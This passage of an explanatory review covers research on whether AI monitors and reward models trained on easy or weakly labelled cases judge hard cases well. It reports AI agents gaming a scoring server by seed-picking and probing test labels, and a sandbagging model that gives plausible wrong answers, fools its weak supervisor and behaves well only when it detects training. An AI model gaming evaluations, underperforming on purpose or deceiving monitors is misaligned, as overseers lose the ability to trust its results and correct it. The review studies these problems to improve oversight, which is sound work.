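*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which its researchers presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They ignored human opinions of difficulty and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It starts from a record of which test-takers answered which questions correctly, and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that

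P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale.

The team used language models as the test-takers, collecting published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets, including ARC, GSM8k and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The difficulty rankings hardly changed when the team used only a quarter of the models. Newer models that were not used to produce the rankings also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

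One study sorted each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. For each group, it fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on that group alone and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups, but its accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the range onwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

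### Why the results differ

One explanation, which *Revisiting* favours, is that the questions people find hard are often not the ones models find hard. The paper found little correlation between human and model difficulty on most datasets. For example, one third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest group for models, and two models with more than 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was in the easiest group. If human difficulty has little to do with model difficulty, Hase and colleagues' easy and hard sets would both have contained a mixture of questions that models find easy and hard, which would explain why training on the easy set carried over to the hard one.

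This can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues' models were less accurate on questions that people found harder, and the team reported similar results with their model-based measure of difficulty. Human difficulty also matters more to a monitor's developers, because it determines which cases they can label. If a case confuses models but not people, the developers can label it and add it to the training set. The dangerous cases are hard for both, and neither study isolated them.

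The studies also divided difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues compared two or three broad groups, such as high school and college. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used ten groups, so it could test much wider gaps, and its results agree with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw between eighth-grade and third-grade training. But narrower groups contain fewer questions. In the smallest of its six datasets, each group has about 76, so one question changes the accuracy by 1.3 points, and some of the gains and losses must be due to chance.

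The choice of baseline matters at least as much. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports how many points a model gained over its score before training on the questions. Its models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had less to learn about the format than the plain Llama-2 models did. On ARC, it found almost no gain from training on any group, and describes this as a lack of generalisation. But training on hard questions barely helped with hard questions either, so this result doesn't show that training on easy ones is the problem. The MMLU-Pro result is better evidence of a real limit on easy-to-hard generalisation, because training on questions of similar difficulty did help there.

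The SGR has the opposite fault, because it can make a tiny gain look impressive. Suppose a model scores 70% on hard questions before training, 71.5% after easy training and 72% after hard training. The SGR is 1.5/2, or 75%, because easy training achieved three quarters of the gain from hard training. Measured in points gained, the same result would look like a failure, since the model still gets 28.5% of the questions wrong, compared with 30% before.

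This may have happened with the middle Llama-2 model on MMLU, which had an SGR of 75%. Hase and colleagues report that accuracy after easy and hard training never differed by more than 0.4 points. If 0.4 points was a quarter of the gap, the whole gap was about 1.6 points. With 603 test questions, an accuracy figure can easily be two points off by chance, so the 75% figure means very little. SGR is more informative when the gap is larger. In an example from a talk by Hase and colleagues, a model scored 83.1% untrained, 89.7% after easy training and 89.9% after hard training, for an SGR of 97% on a gap of 6.8 points.

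The two sets of results are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. When the gap in difficulty is moderate, training on easy questions often gives most of the benefit of training on hard ones, though that benefit may be only a few points. A wide gap can remove the benefit of training on easy questions altogether. For a monitor, the underlying model's ability on hard cases therefore matters at least as much as the choice of training data.

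### Questions with known answers

All of these experiments used public datasets, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers in training. Hase and colleagues noticed that one of their models, Qwen-72B, appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA. A model that has memorised the answers to hard questions may need only a few easy examples to start giving them, and its high score would then not be evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar case. The software company's 30,000-line change is new, so no model can have memorised whether it is sound.

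Even if a model hasn't memorised the answers, its original training data contains a great deal of human writing about school and college subjects. Hase and colleagues see this as part of the design, since they wanted to find out whether training on easy questions could bring out knowledge the model already had. Burns and colleagues warn that it may make the task artificially easy. Future models may know things that no person has written down, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out. Hase and colleagues suggest testing this by training a model on easy questions from before a certain date and then giving it hard ones about later events.

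A hard test set also needs correct labels, but labels get less reliable as questions get harder. Hase and colleagues say they couldn't have labelled all of their test questions themselves. They cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions and at most 72% of difficult graduate-level questions. Such questions are also scarce. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* left a graduate-level science dataset out of its main results because each group would have had fewer than 55 questions.

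Because the labels come from people, these tests also can't distinguish Christiano and colleagues' direct translator from their human simulator.

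## Do reward models trained on easy problems judge hard solutions correctly?

Reward models score another model's work, which is closer to monitoring than answering exam questions is. Researchers mostly test reward models on mathematics, where a computer can check a final answer even when an expert would need hours to check the reasoning behind it.

### How reward models choose between solutions

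Developers train an outcome reward model by having a language model write many solutions to each problem, then checking each final answer against the known one. The reward model learns to predict which solutions end in the right answer. Nobody has to read the solutions, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

A process reward model needs a label for every step. People can provide these labels, but this is slow. Developers can also estimate them by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that process reward models therefore tend to measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, which is possible even when the step is invalid.

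The step scores must then be combined into one score for the whole solution, usually by taking the lowest or multiplying them together. The choice matters for long solutions. If twenty steps each score 0.95, the lowest score is 0.95 but the product is 0.36.

Developers often use these scores to re-rank solutions, which means having a model write several and using the reward model to choose an answer. Best-of-n takes the solution with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that give the same answer, and takes the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model writes five solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 15:

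| Solution | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.6 |

A plain majority vote gives 12, by three to two. Best-of-n also gives 12, because solution 1 has the highest score. Weighted voting gives 15, since the totals are 1.1 for 12 and 1.3 for 15.

Weighted voting gets this problem right even though the reward model gave its highest score to a wrong solution. A monitor that accepted anything above 0.5 would have let that solution through. Like AUROC, re-ranking doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can give good results even when the verdicts on individual solutions are poor.

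### Training on levels 1 to 3, testing on levels 4 and 5

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. The reward models and the models that wrote the solutions were all versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They learned only from easy problems.

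Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easy levels. Even the 7-billion-parameter reward model helped select better solutions from those the 34-billion-parameter model had written. On a test set of 500 problems from all levels, the larger model reached 52.5% by re-ranking 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting reached 46.0% with 256 solutions, so some of the difference may come from the extra solutions.

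Sun and colleagues concluded that models that evaluate solutions generalise from easy to hard better than models that write them. But they say they mainly measured how much re-ranking helped, not how often the reward model judged a step correctly. Re-ranking always produces an answer, even if every solution is wrong, whereas a monitor often has only one solution to judge and must decide whether it is good enough. The team also chose not to report a supervision gap recovered (SGR), so it isn't clear how much better a reward model trained on hard problems would have been.

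Their programming experiment tells us a little more, because they also reported how often at least one of the sampled programs was right. They trained an outcome reward model on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs for each test problem. These are the results for the larger model, counting a program as right only if it passed every test:

| Problems | Number | One program, no choice | Reward model's choice of 16 | At least one of 16 right |
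|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100 | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 300 | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 100 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

A perfect judge would have raised the figure in the third column to the one in the fifth. The reward model achieved 44% of that improvement on introductory problems, 41% on interview problems and 17% on competition problems. This is good evidence that its ability to choose between solutions carried over to interview problems. We can conclude little from the competition figure, because it depends on a gain of one problem out of a possible six. The reward model missed more than half of the possible improvement at every level, including the one it was trained on.

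The results were weaker when Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train the model that writes solutions. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. Training it on the known answers to easy problems, without the reward model, had already brought it to 14.1% on hard ones. The remaining 0.8 points is about two of the roughly 260 hard problems.

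The training method also mattered. In a second set of experiments, the model started at 14.9% accuracy on hard problems. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised this to 16.0% when the reward model scored solutions to problems of all levels. Iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, lowered it to 10.7% in the same setting. When the team limited DPO to easy problems, whose final answers it could also check, accuracy rose to 16.0%. DPO may have done worse with problems of all levels because the reward model's scores on hard problems were too unreliable to learn from.

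### Checking the verdicts

Other researchers have checked reward models' verdicts directly, using solutions in which people have marked the mistakes. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in solutions to problems that range from school exercises to olympiad questions. Only about 10% of its problems are open-ended, requiring something like a proof instead of a single answer.

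Pandit and colleagues built a harder test, Hard2Verify, in which 78.5% of the cases are open-ended. They took 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, using the official solutions for reference. They marked a step as wrong if it was false, poorly justified or based on an earlier mistake.

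The team reports two summary measures. Let a be the share of correct items that a monitor accepts and r the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. Then

balanced accuracy = (a + r) / 2

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r)

A monitor that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a balanced F1 of zero, because F1 is low whenever either share is low. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

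| Monitor | Type | Steps: balanced accuracy | Whole solutions: balanced accuracy | First error: balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted, reasoning | 86.5 | 89.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted, reasoning | 78.1 | 83.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted, reasoning | 65.5 | 74.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 56.0 | 61.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.5 |
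| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 55.8 | 66.8 | 37.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Process reward model | 64.2 | 54.7 | 26.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 38.5 | 56.8 | 8.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the same task here. The best prompted reasoning models far outscored every process reward model. But the Qwen reward model beat a prompted model of the same size and family at judging whole solutions and finding first errors, so these results don't show that training a monitor is worse than prompting one. The best prompted models' advantage seems to come from reasoning at length before giving a verdict, which these reward models don't do.

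Weak monitors mostly failed by marking nearly every step as correct. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 54.3% on steps and a balanced F1 of 18.4%, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 10% of incorrect ones. By the same calculation, the Qwen reward model accepted about 90% of correct steps and rejected about 22% of incorrect ones. The software company's monitor would be dangerous if it failed like this, because its scores would be reassuring whether or not the code was sound.

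Factors other than difficulty may have contributed to the fall from 78.3 to 37.3. The solutions in Hard2Verify come from stronger models, more of them are proofs, and the annotators were strict about justification. A reward model that has learned to judge whether a step can lead to a correct answer has no clear target when the task is a proof. Pandit and colleagues also used a fixed threshold to turn the reward models' scores into verdicts, so some of the models may have ranked the steps better than their verdicts suggest. However, a monitor's developers would also struggle to choose a threshold without labelled hard cases.

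### Harder problems and stronger writers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated two of these causes. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, then judge their own and each other's solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. The models were prompted to act as monitors, not trained to, so the results show how a monitor's verdicts change as problems get harder but not how training on easy cases affects those verdicts.

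On harder problems, the monitors rejected more of the correct solutions, probably because a monitor often solves the problem itself and compares the answers. If it makes a mistake, it can reject a solution that is correct. GPT-4o's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution to a hard problem. The monitors' ability to catch incorrect solutions showed no clear trend as difficulty increased. Two models that reasoned at greater length also rejected more of the correct solutions to harder problems, but they caught fewer of the incorrect ones.

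Errors were harder to catch when a stronger model wrote the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, while strong models are more likely to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The results on Hard2Verify fit this pattern, since three of the strongest models of 2025 wrote the solutions and weak monitors accepted almost everything.

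A more capable monitor helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the monitor's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely improved. GPT-4o was little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems. But the strongest monitors tested were much less capable than GPT-5, so stronger monitors will probably exceed 65%.

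So even if the software company's monitor has a good record on short changes by last year's AI, it could miss more faults after the company upgrades the AI that writes its code. The engineers should at least retest the monitor on the new model's short changes, which they can still label.

### What the reward model has learned

A reward model can transfer well to hard problems without having learned the property its developers wanted. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested this with 69 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned LLaMA models to choose the response that better follows an instruction, then evaluated them on a different kind of instruction or response. Some pairs simply differed a lot, such as English and Spanish, or arithmetic and university mathematics. Others tested whether the models had learned a particular wrong lesson,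 such as preferring answers that flatter the user.

The team also trained each model directly on the test task to find out which cases it was able to judge correctly. They then calculated the share of those cases it still got right when trained only on the original task. Each case had two responses to choose from, so guessing would score about 50%. The average was 85% for large changes of task, including those from easy to hard problems, and 53% for changes designed to reveal whether a model had learned the wrong lesson in training.

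The models that did well on the first kind of change did badly on the second. Clymer and colleagues therefore concluded that the models favoured responses that resemble internet text and hadn't learned to judge whether a response follows instructions. For example, models trained on everyday requests did poorly on questions about common misconceptions, where the popular answer is false. Results for truthfulness were similar. Methods that read the model's internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviour that merely accompanies it.

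These were small models by current standards, and the team chose the second kind of change because it expected trouble there, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how often monitors fail in practice. It does show that a good easy-to-hard result is weak evidence about what a reward model has learned.

The design of the reward model also affects what it learns. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model has no scoring layer, and its score depends on how much more likely training has made the response:

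score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Developers can train both kinds from the same model on the same data, but implicit ones tend to generalise worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced this to implicit models' greater sensitivity to wording. Training an explicit model to prefer one response also raises the scores of others with similar internal representations, which usually have similar meanings. Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so a response that means the same thing in different words may not gain a higher score, and its score may even fall.

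In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on the original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models remained perfectly accurate, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

After training on general conversations, explicit models judged paraphrased or translated responses correctly 66.5% of the time, against 60.2% for implicit models, but implicit models were more accurate on mathematics and code, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues didn't test harder problems, so we don't know which kind judges them more accurately. Difficult solutions may use terms and methods that never appear in easy ones, which would be a reason to worry about implicit models in particular.

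### Combining weak judges

If no single reward model is reliable, several together might be. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and prompted monitors in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question, and Weaver chose one. Weaver's average accuracy over four sets of questions was 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for a perfect judge. The reward model with the best published ranking reached only 72.7%, and a simple average of the top ten reached 69.1%, which was worse than majority voting.

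Weaver does better than a simple average because it gives more weight to the more accurate judges. It estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree, with correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. To see how this can work, suppose three judges make independent mistakes and are equally accurate on good and bad responses. If two of them have accuracies p and q, they agree with probability

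A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so that 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. If A is the agreement rate, the values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is judge 1's accuracy, (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p is 0.9 if the judge is better than chance. The same calculation, which needs no labels, gives 0.8 and 0.7 for judges 2 and 3.

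This seems to get around the lack of labels on hard cases, but it depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If all three judges accept the same convincing errors and each pair agrees 95% of the time, the formula gives each judge an accuracy of about 97%, however often they are wrong. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added more judges, partly, they thought, because the judges shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble on a set of olympiad-style problems for which few responses were correct. Like Sun and colleagues, the team measured how well the method chose the best response, not how accurately it judged each one.

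### Is judging easier than producing?

Sun and colleagues relied on the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. This clearly holds for some tasks, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. Razin and colleagues trained a small model as an implicit reward model to recognise these routes. It identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but couldn't produce a single correct route itself.

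Long proofs can't be checked so simply, but judging them still seems to be easier than writing them. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions in Hard2Verify (about 6%) were correct throughout, while it judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of 78.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a judge can reach 50% by guessing and someone writing a proof can't. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that solving and judging are closely linked, since the monitors often judged a solution by attempting the problem themselves.

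Judging solutions can be easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough. If a monitor correctly judged 78% of correct solutions and 78% of incorrect ones, it would accept about 3 of the 4 correct solutions among those 72 and 15 of the 68 incorrect ones, so five out of six accepted solutions would be wrong. The software company's AI presumably produces a higher share of correct solutions. If 90 of every 100 changes were sound, the same monitor would accept about 70 sound changes and 2 faulty ones, and the engineers would have to deal with the 20 sound changes it wrongly rejected.

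## Can a monitor learn from a supervisor weaker than itself?

The software company's engineers could guess labels for the very large changes and hope that the monitor learns to judge better than they do. Testing this with people would be slow, so researchers usually replace the engineers with a small language model.

### The experiment and its first results

Burns and colleagues established the method in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. For reward modelling, they fine-tuned the small model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then used its choices on new pairs as weak labels to train the large model (the student). They compared the student with a copy of the large model trained on true labels (the ceiling) and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR).

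*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which also trains reward models on weak labels, uses the standard formula for turning the scores of two replies into a prediction:

P(first reply is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If the small model chose the first reply, training raises the first score relative to the second, whether or not the choice was right.

Burns and colleagues tried three types of task:

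| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | Most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning on the replies |

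Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the results were poorest for reward modelling, which is the closest of the three to monitoring. If a supervisor scored 65% and the ceiling was 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 66%. Burns and colleagues left open why reward models did so much worse than models trained on the language tasks.

Bootstrapping means crossing a wide gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model in several steps. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Bootstrapping helped with chess, where large gaps had been the problem, but it made no difference to reward models in early tests.

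The extra fine-tuning did help reward models. Before using any weak labels, the team trained the student to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without telling it which ones people preferred. They hoped this would make the qualities people look for in a reply more salient to the student. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student may have learned from better writing than a weak supervisor could provide.

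### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training pushes the student to match its supervisor, so with unlimited data it should become a perfect copy, with a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between the models was large. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR for reward models by about 5 points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

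The team also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor is right in 70 of 100 cases and the student agrees with it in 80. Even if the student agrees in all 70 correct cases, it must have copied at least 10 of the 30 mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were copying some of their supervisors' mistakes.

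A student can copy its supervisor's mistakes on new cases only if those mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if the engineers tend to approve any change with a long list of passing tests, the monitor can match their labels better by doing the same. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in early experiments with different kinds of artificial mistakes, where students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

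Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. This is encouraging, but the result may depend on the supervisor being another language model.

Flawed labels can also improve a model's internal representations. On some of the language tasks, linear probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When the team fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a probe on true ones, the probe reached 78%. The software company could similarly fine-tune a model on the engineers' guesses about large changes, then train a probe on their reliable labels for short ones. However, the true labels in the experiment weren't limited to easy cases, so the result might not carry over.

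### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss is an addition to training that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. A simplified version for yes-or-no questions trains the student towards a mixture of the two opinions:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets its weight in the training target. Suppose the supervisor gives a 40% chance that a code change is faulty, while the student's answer rounds to 1, meaning "faulty". Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.4, which counts as "sound". With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so the student continues to classify the change as faulty. If the supervisor gave a 0% chance of a fault, the target would be 0.5, which favours neither answer. In this version,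 the student can therefore keep its own answer more easily when the supervisor is unsure than when it is confident.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students copy their supervisors' mistakes less often. But it made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it gave little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size.

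The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it can only help if those are mostly right. They probably were on many of the language tasks, because the largest models could often do them about as well from five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning. But if a monitor initially judges well-presented changes to be sound, the confidence loss will strengthen that tendency.

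Liu and colleagues proposed a related remedy for students that learn misleading associations. After training the student on the weak labels, they retrained it on only the cases where it was most confident. This consistently improved results on image tasks across ten pairs of models when rare cases made up very different shares of the supervisor's and student's data. This remedy, too, depends on the student's confident answers being mostly right.

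### Methods found by automated researchers

Much higher PGRs are possible on a single dataset. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a student model to learn from a weak supervisor. The student's task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion.

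Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine Claude agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. They wrote and ran their own experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and could send their student's answers to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

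*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several of the methods the agents found. One of the simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples that the supervisor labelled most confidently, then more gently on all of them. Another reached a PGR of 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's own representations. A label could fit well because, for example, the student represented that example as similar to others with the same label.

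The experimenters then tried two of the methods on new tasks, retuning their settings but not changing how they worked. The student had to judge whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Some of the test programs were for harder problems than any in the training data, so the 0.47 is modest evidence that the best method can help with harder cases.

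Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. It works by correcting the supervisor's labels:

1. Before any training, the student compares each pair of replies several times, with different prompts and with the replies in both orders.
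2. A statistical model uses these answers and the weak labels to estimate how likely the supervisor is to be wrong in each case.
3. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new answers are the basis for another round of corrections.

With Sonnet 4, the gain was only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues think the model's initial preferences on production data were too weak to correct the labels, and that letting it reason before answering might have made those preferences clearer. The method that failed on code had a similar problem, since it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics. Both methods seem to have failed where the student had little reliable judgement of its own, which may also be true of a monitor on its hardest cases.

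Because the agents could submit answers without limit, they could also tune their methods to the test set. One tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting points for training), picked the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. Others worked out the true labels of individual test cases by changing one answer and checking whether the PGR went up. On the mathematics task, an agent ignored the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the cases of cheating it found.

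Testing on different data from the same task didn't always expose these shortcuts. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the out-of-distribution tests. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on entirely new ones. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to score better on several public benchmarks for problems such as deception.

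The PGR of 0.97 shows that most of the gap could be closed on one task when thousands of choices could be compared using true labels. The software company couldn't run the same search on its large changes because it has no true labels for them. It would have to use a method that worked elsewhere, so the results on new tasks are a better guide to what it could expect.

### Supervisors who are also out of their depth

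In the standard experiment, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. But the company's engineers would label 30,000-line changes after learning mostly from much shorter ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) tested supervisors in this position.

In one experiment, a small image model trained on ordinary photographs supervised a stronger model by labelling photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted. The stronger model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption. On three other image datasets, covering wildlife, medical and satellite pictures, it averaged 46.8% accuracy, only about one point better than the supervisor and well below the ceiling of 81.2%.

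The text results were less clear. On product reviews, one student's PGR was 31% for the kind of reviewers the supervisor had learned from and 11% for new ones. But the student gained about the same amount over its supervisor in both cases, 0.5 and 0.4 points. The PGR differed mainly because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 1.6 points in the first case and 4.0 in the second. The student also had more training data when the reviewers were new.

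Jeon and colleagues also trained supervisors to judge which replies were more helpful, then had them judge which were less harmful. Students trained on these judgements recovered 21.8% of the performance gap, compared with 23.3% for students whose supervisors were trained to judge harmlessness, but the first group had three times as much data. Both figures are based on GPT-4o's assessment of the students' own replies, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors.

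The team's RAVEN method improved these results by using three supervisors. The student first trains on the examples where all three agree, then trains on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. On the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness, PGR rose to 58.9%, compared with 40.6% for a simple average of the supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it had no true labels to compare them against.

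The software company could have several engineers label each large change and train the monitor first on the changes whose labels they agree on. But RAVEN's supervisors mostly differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures how human experts differ. As with Weaver's judges, the engineers' agreement would be misleading if they all missed the same faults.

### A model that gives wrong answers on purpose

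So far, the student has been trying to match its labels. A capable model might instead hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak supervision could overcome this, and The Decoder describes their study in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*.

One team trained a model organism, a model deliberately given a bad behaviour for others to study. When instructed to, the model gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time. A second team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. They had ten verified answers and one of two weaker supervisors, GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B.

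The second team could use a supervisor in two ways. In imitation training, the model learned to reproduce answers that the supervisor had written. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and the supervisor graded them, which is much closer to what a monitor does. The table shows how much of its full performance the model recovered:

| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
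| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94%, but 40% on mathematics with Llama 3.1-8B |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning with the supervisor's grades | Almost no improvement on olympiad mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

Reinforcement learning failed on its own because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised the supervisor's grades but not the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning using only the ten verified answers also failed, because the model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Imitation training first made the model less prone to wrong answers, and reinforcement learning could then reward the correct ones that appeared. The combination worked even on a model that had already learned to deceive the supervisor.

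The combination worked much less well when the model could tell training from real use. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. Such a model can answer correctly during training, leaving training nothing to correct, and then go back to wrong answers afterwards. A monitor built from it could do the same, judging correctly every case that its developers might check.

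These results may be optimistic even for models that can't recognise training. Model organisms are often fragile, and some stop misbehaving after almost any further training, such as training to talk like a pirate. A model that had developed the misbehaviour by itself might be harder to change. The tasks were also short, and on a long programming job the model would have many more chances to make an error that looks accidental.

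### People are not small language models

All of these experiments use one model's mistakes to represent people's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may understate the problem of copying. Their large models had no particular practice at predicting smaller models' errors. But language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting what people will believe, including their mistaken beliefs. With human supervisors, larger students might therefore copy more mistakes rather than fewer.

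In most of the experiments, the supervisor labels a fixed set of cases that nobody chose in order to mislead it. People who supervise an AI may instead be judging work from a system that has learned what they approve of, in which case their errors will be concentrated on the work that looks best to them. The reinforcement learning in Ryd and colleagues' study comes closest to this situation, and the model there did learn to fool its supervisor.

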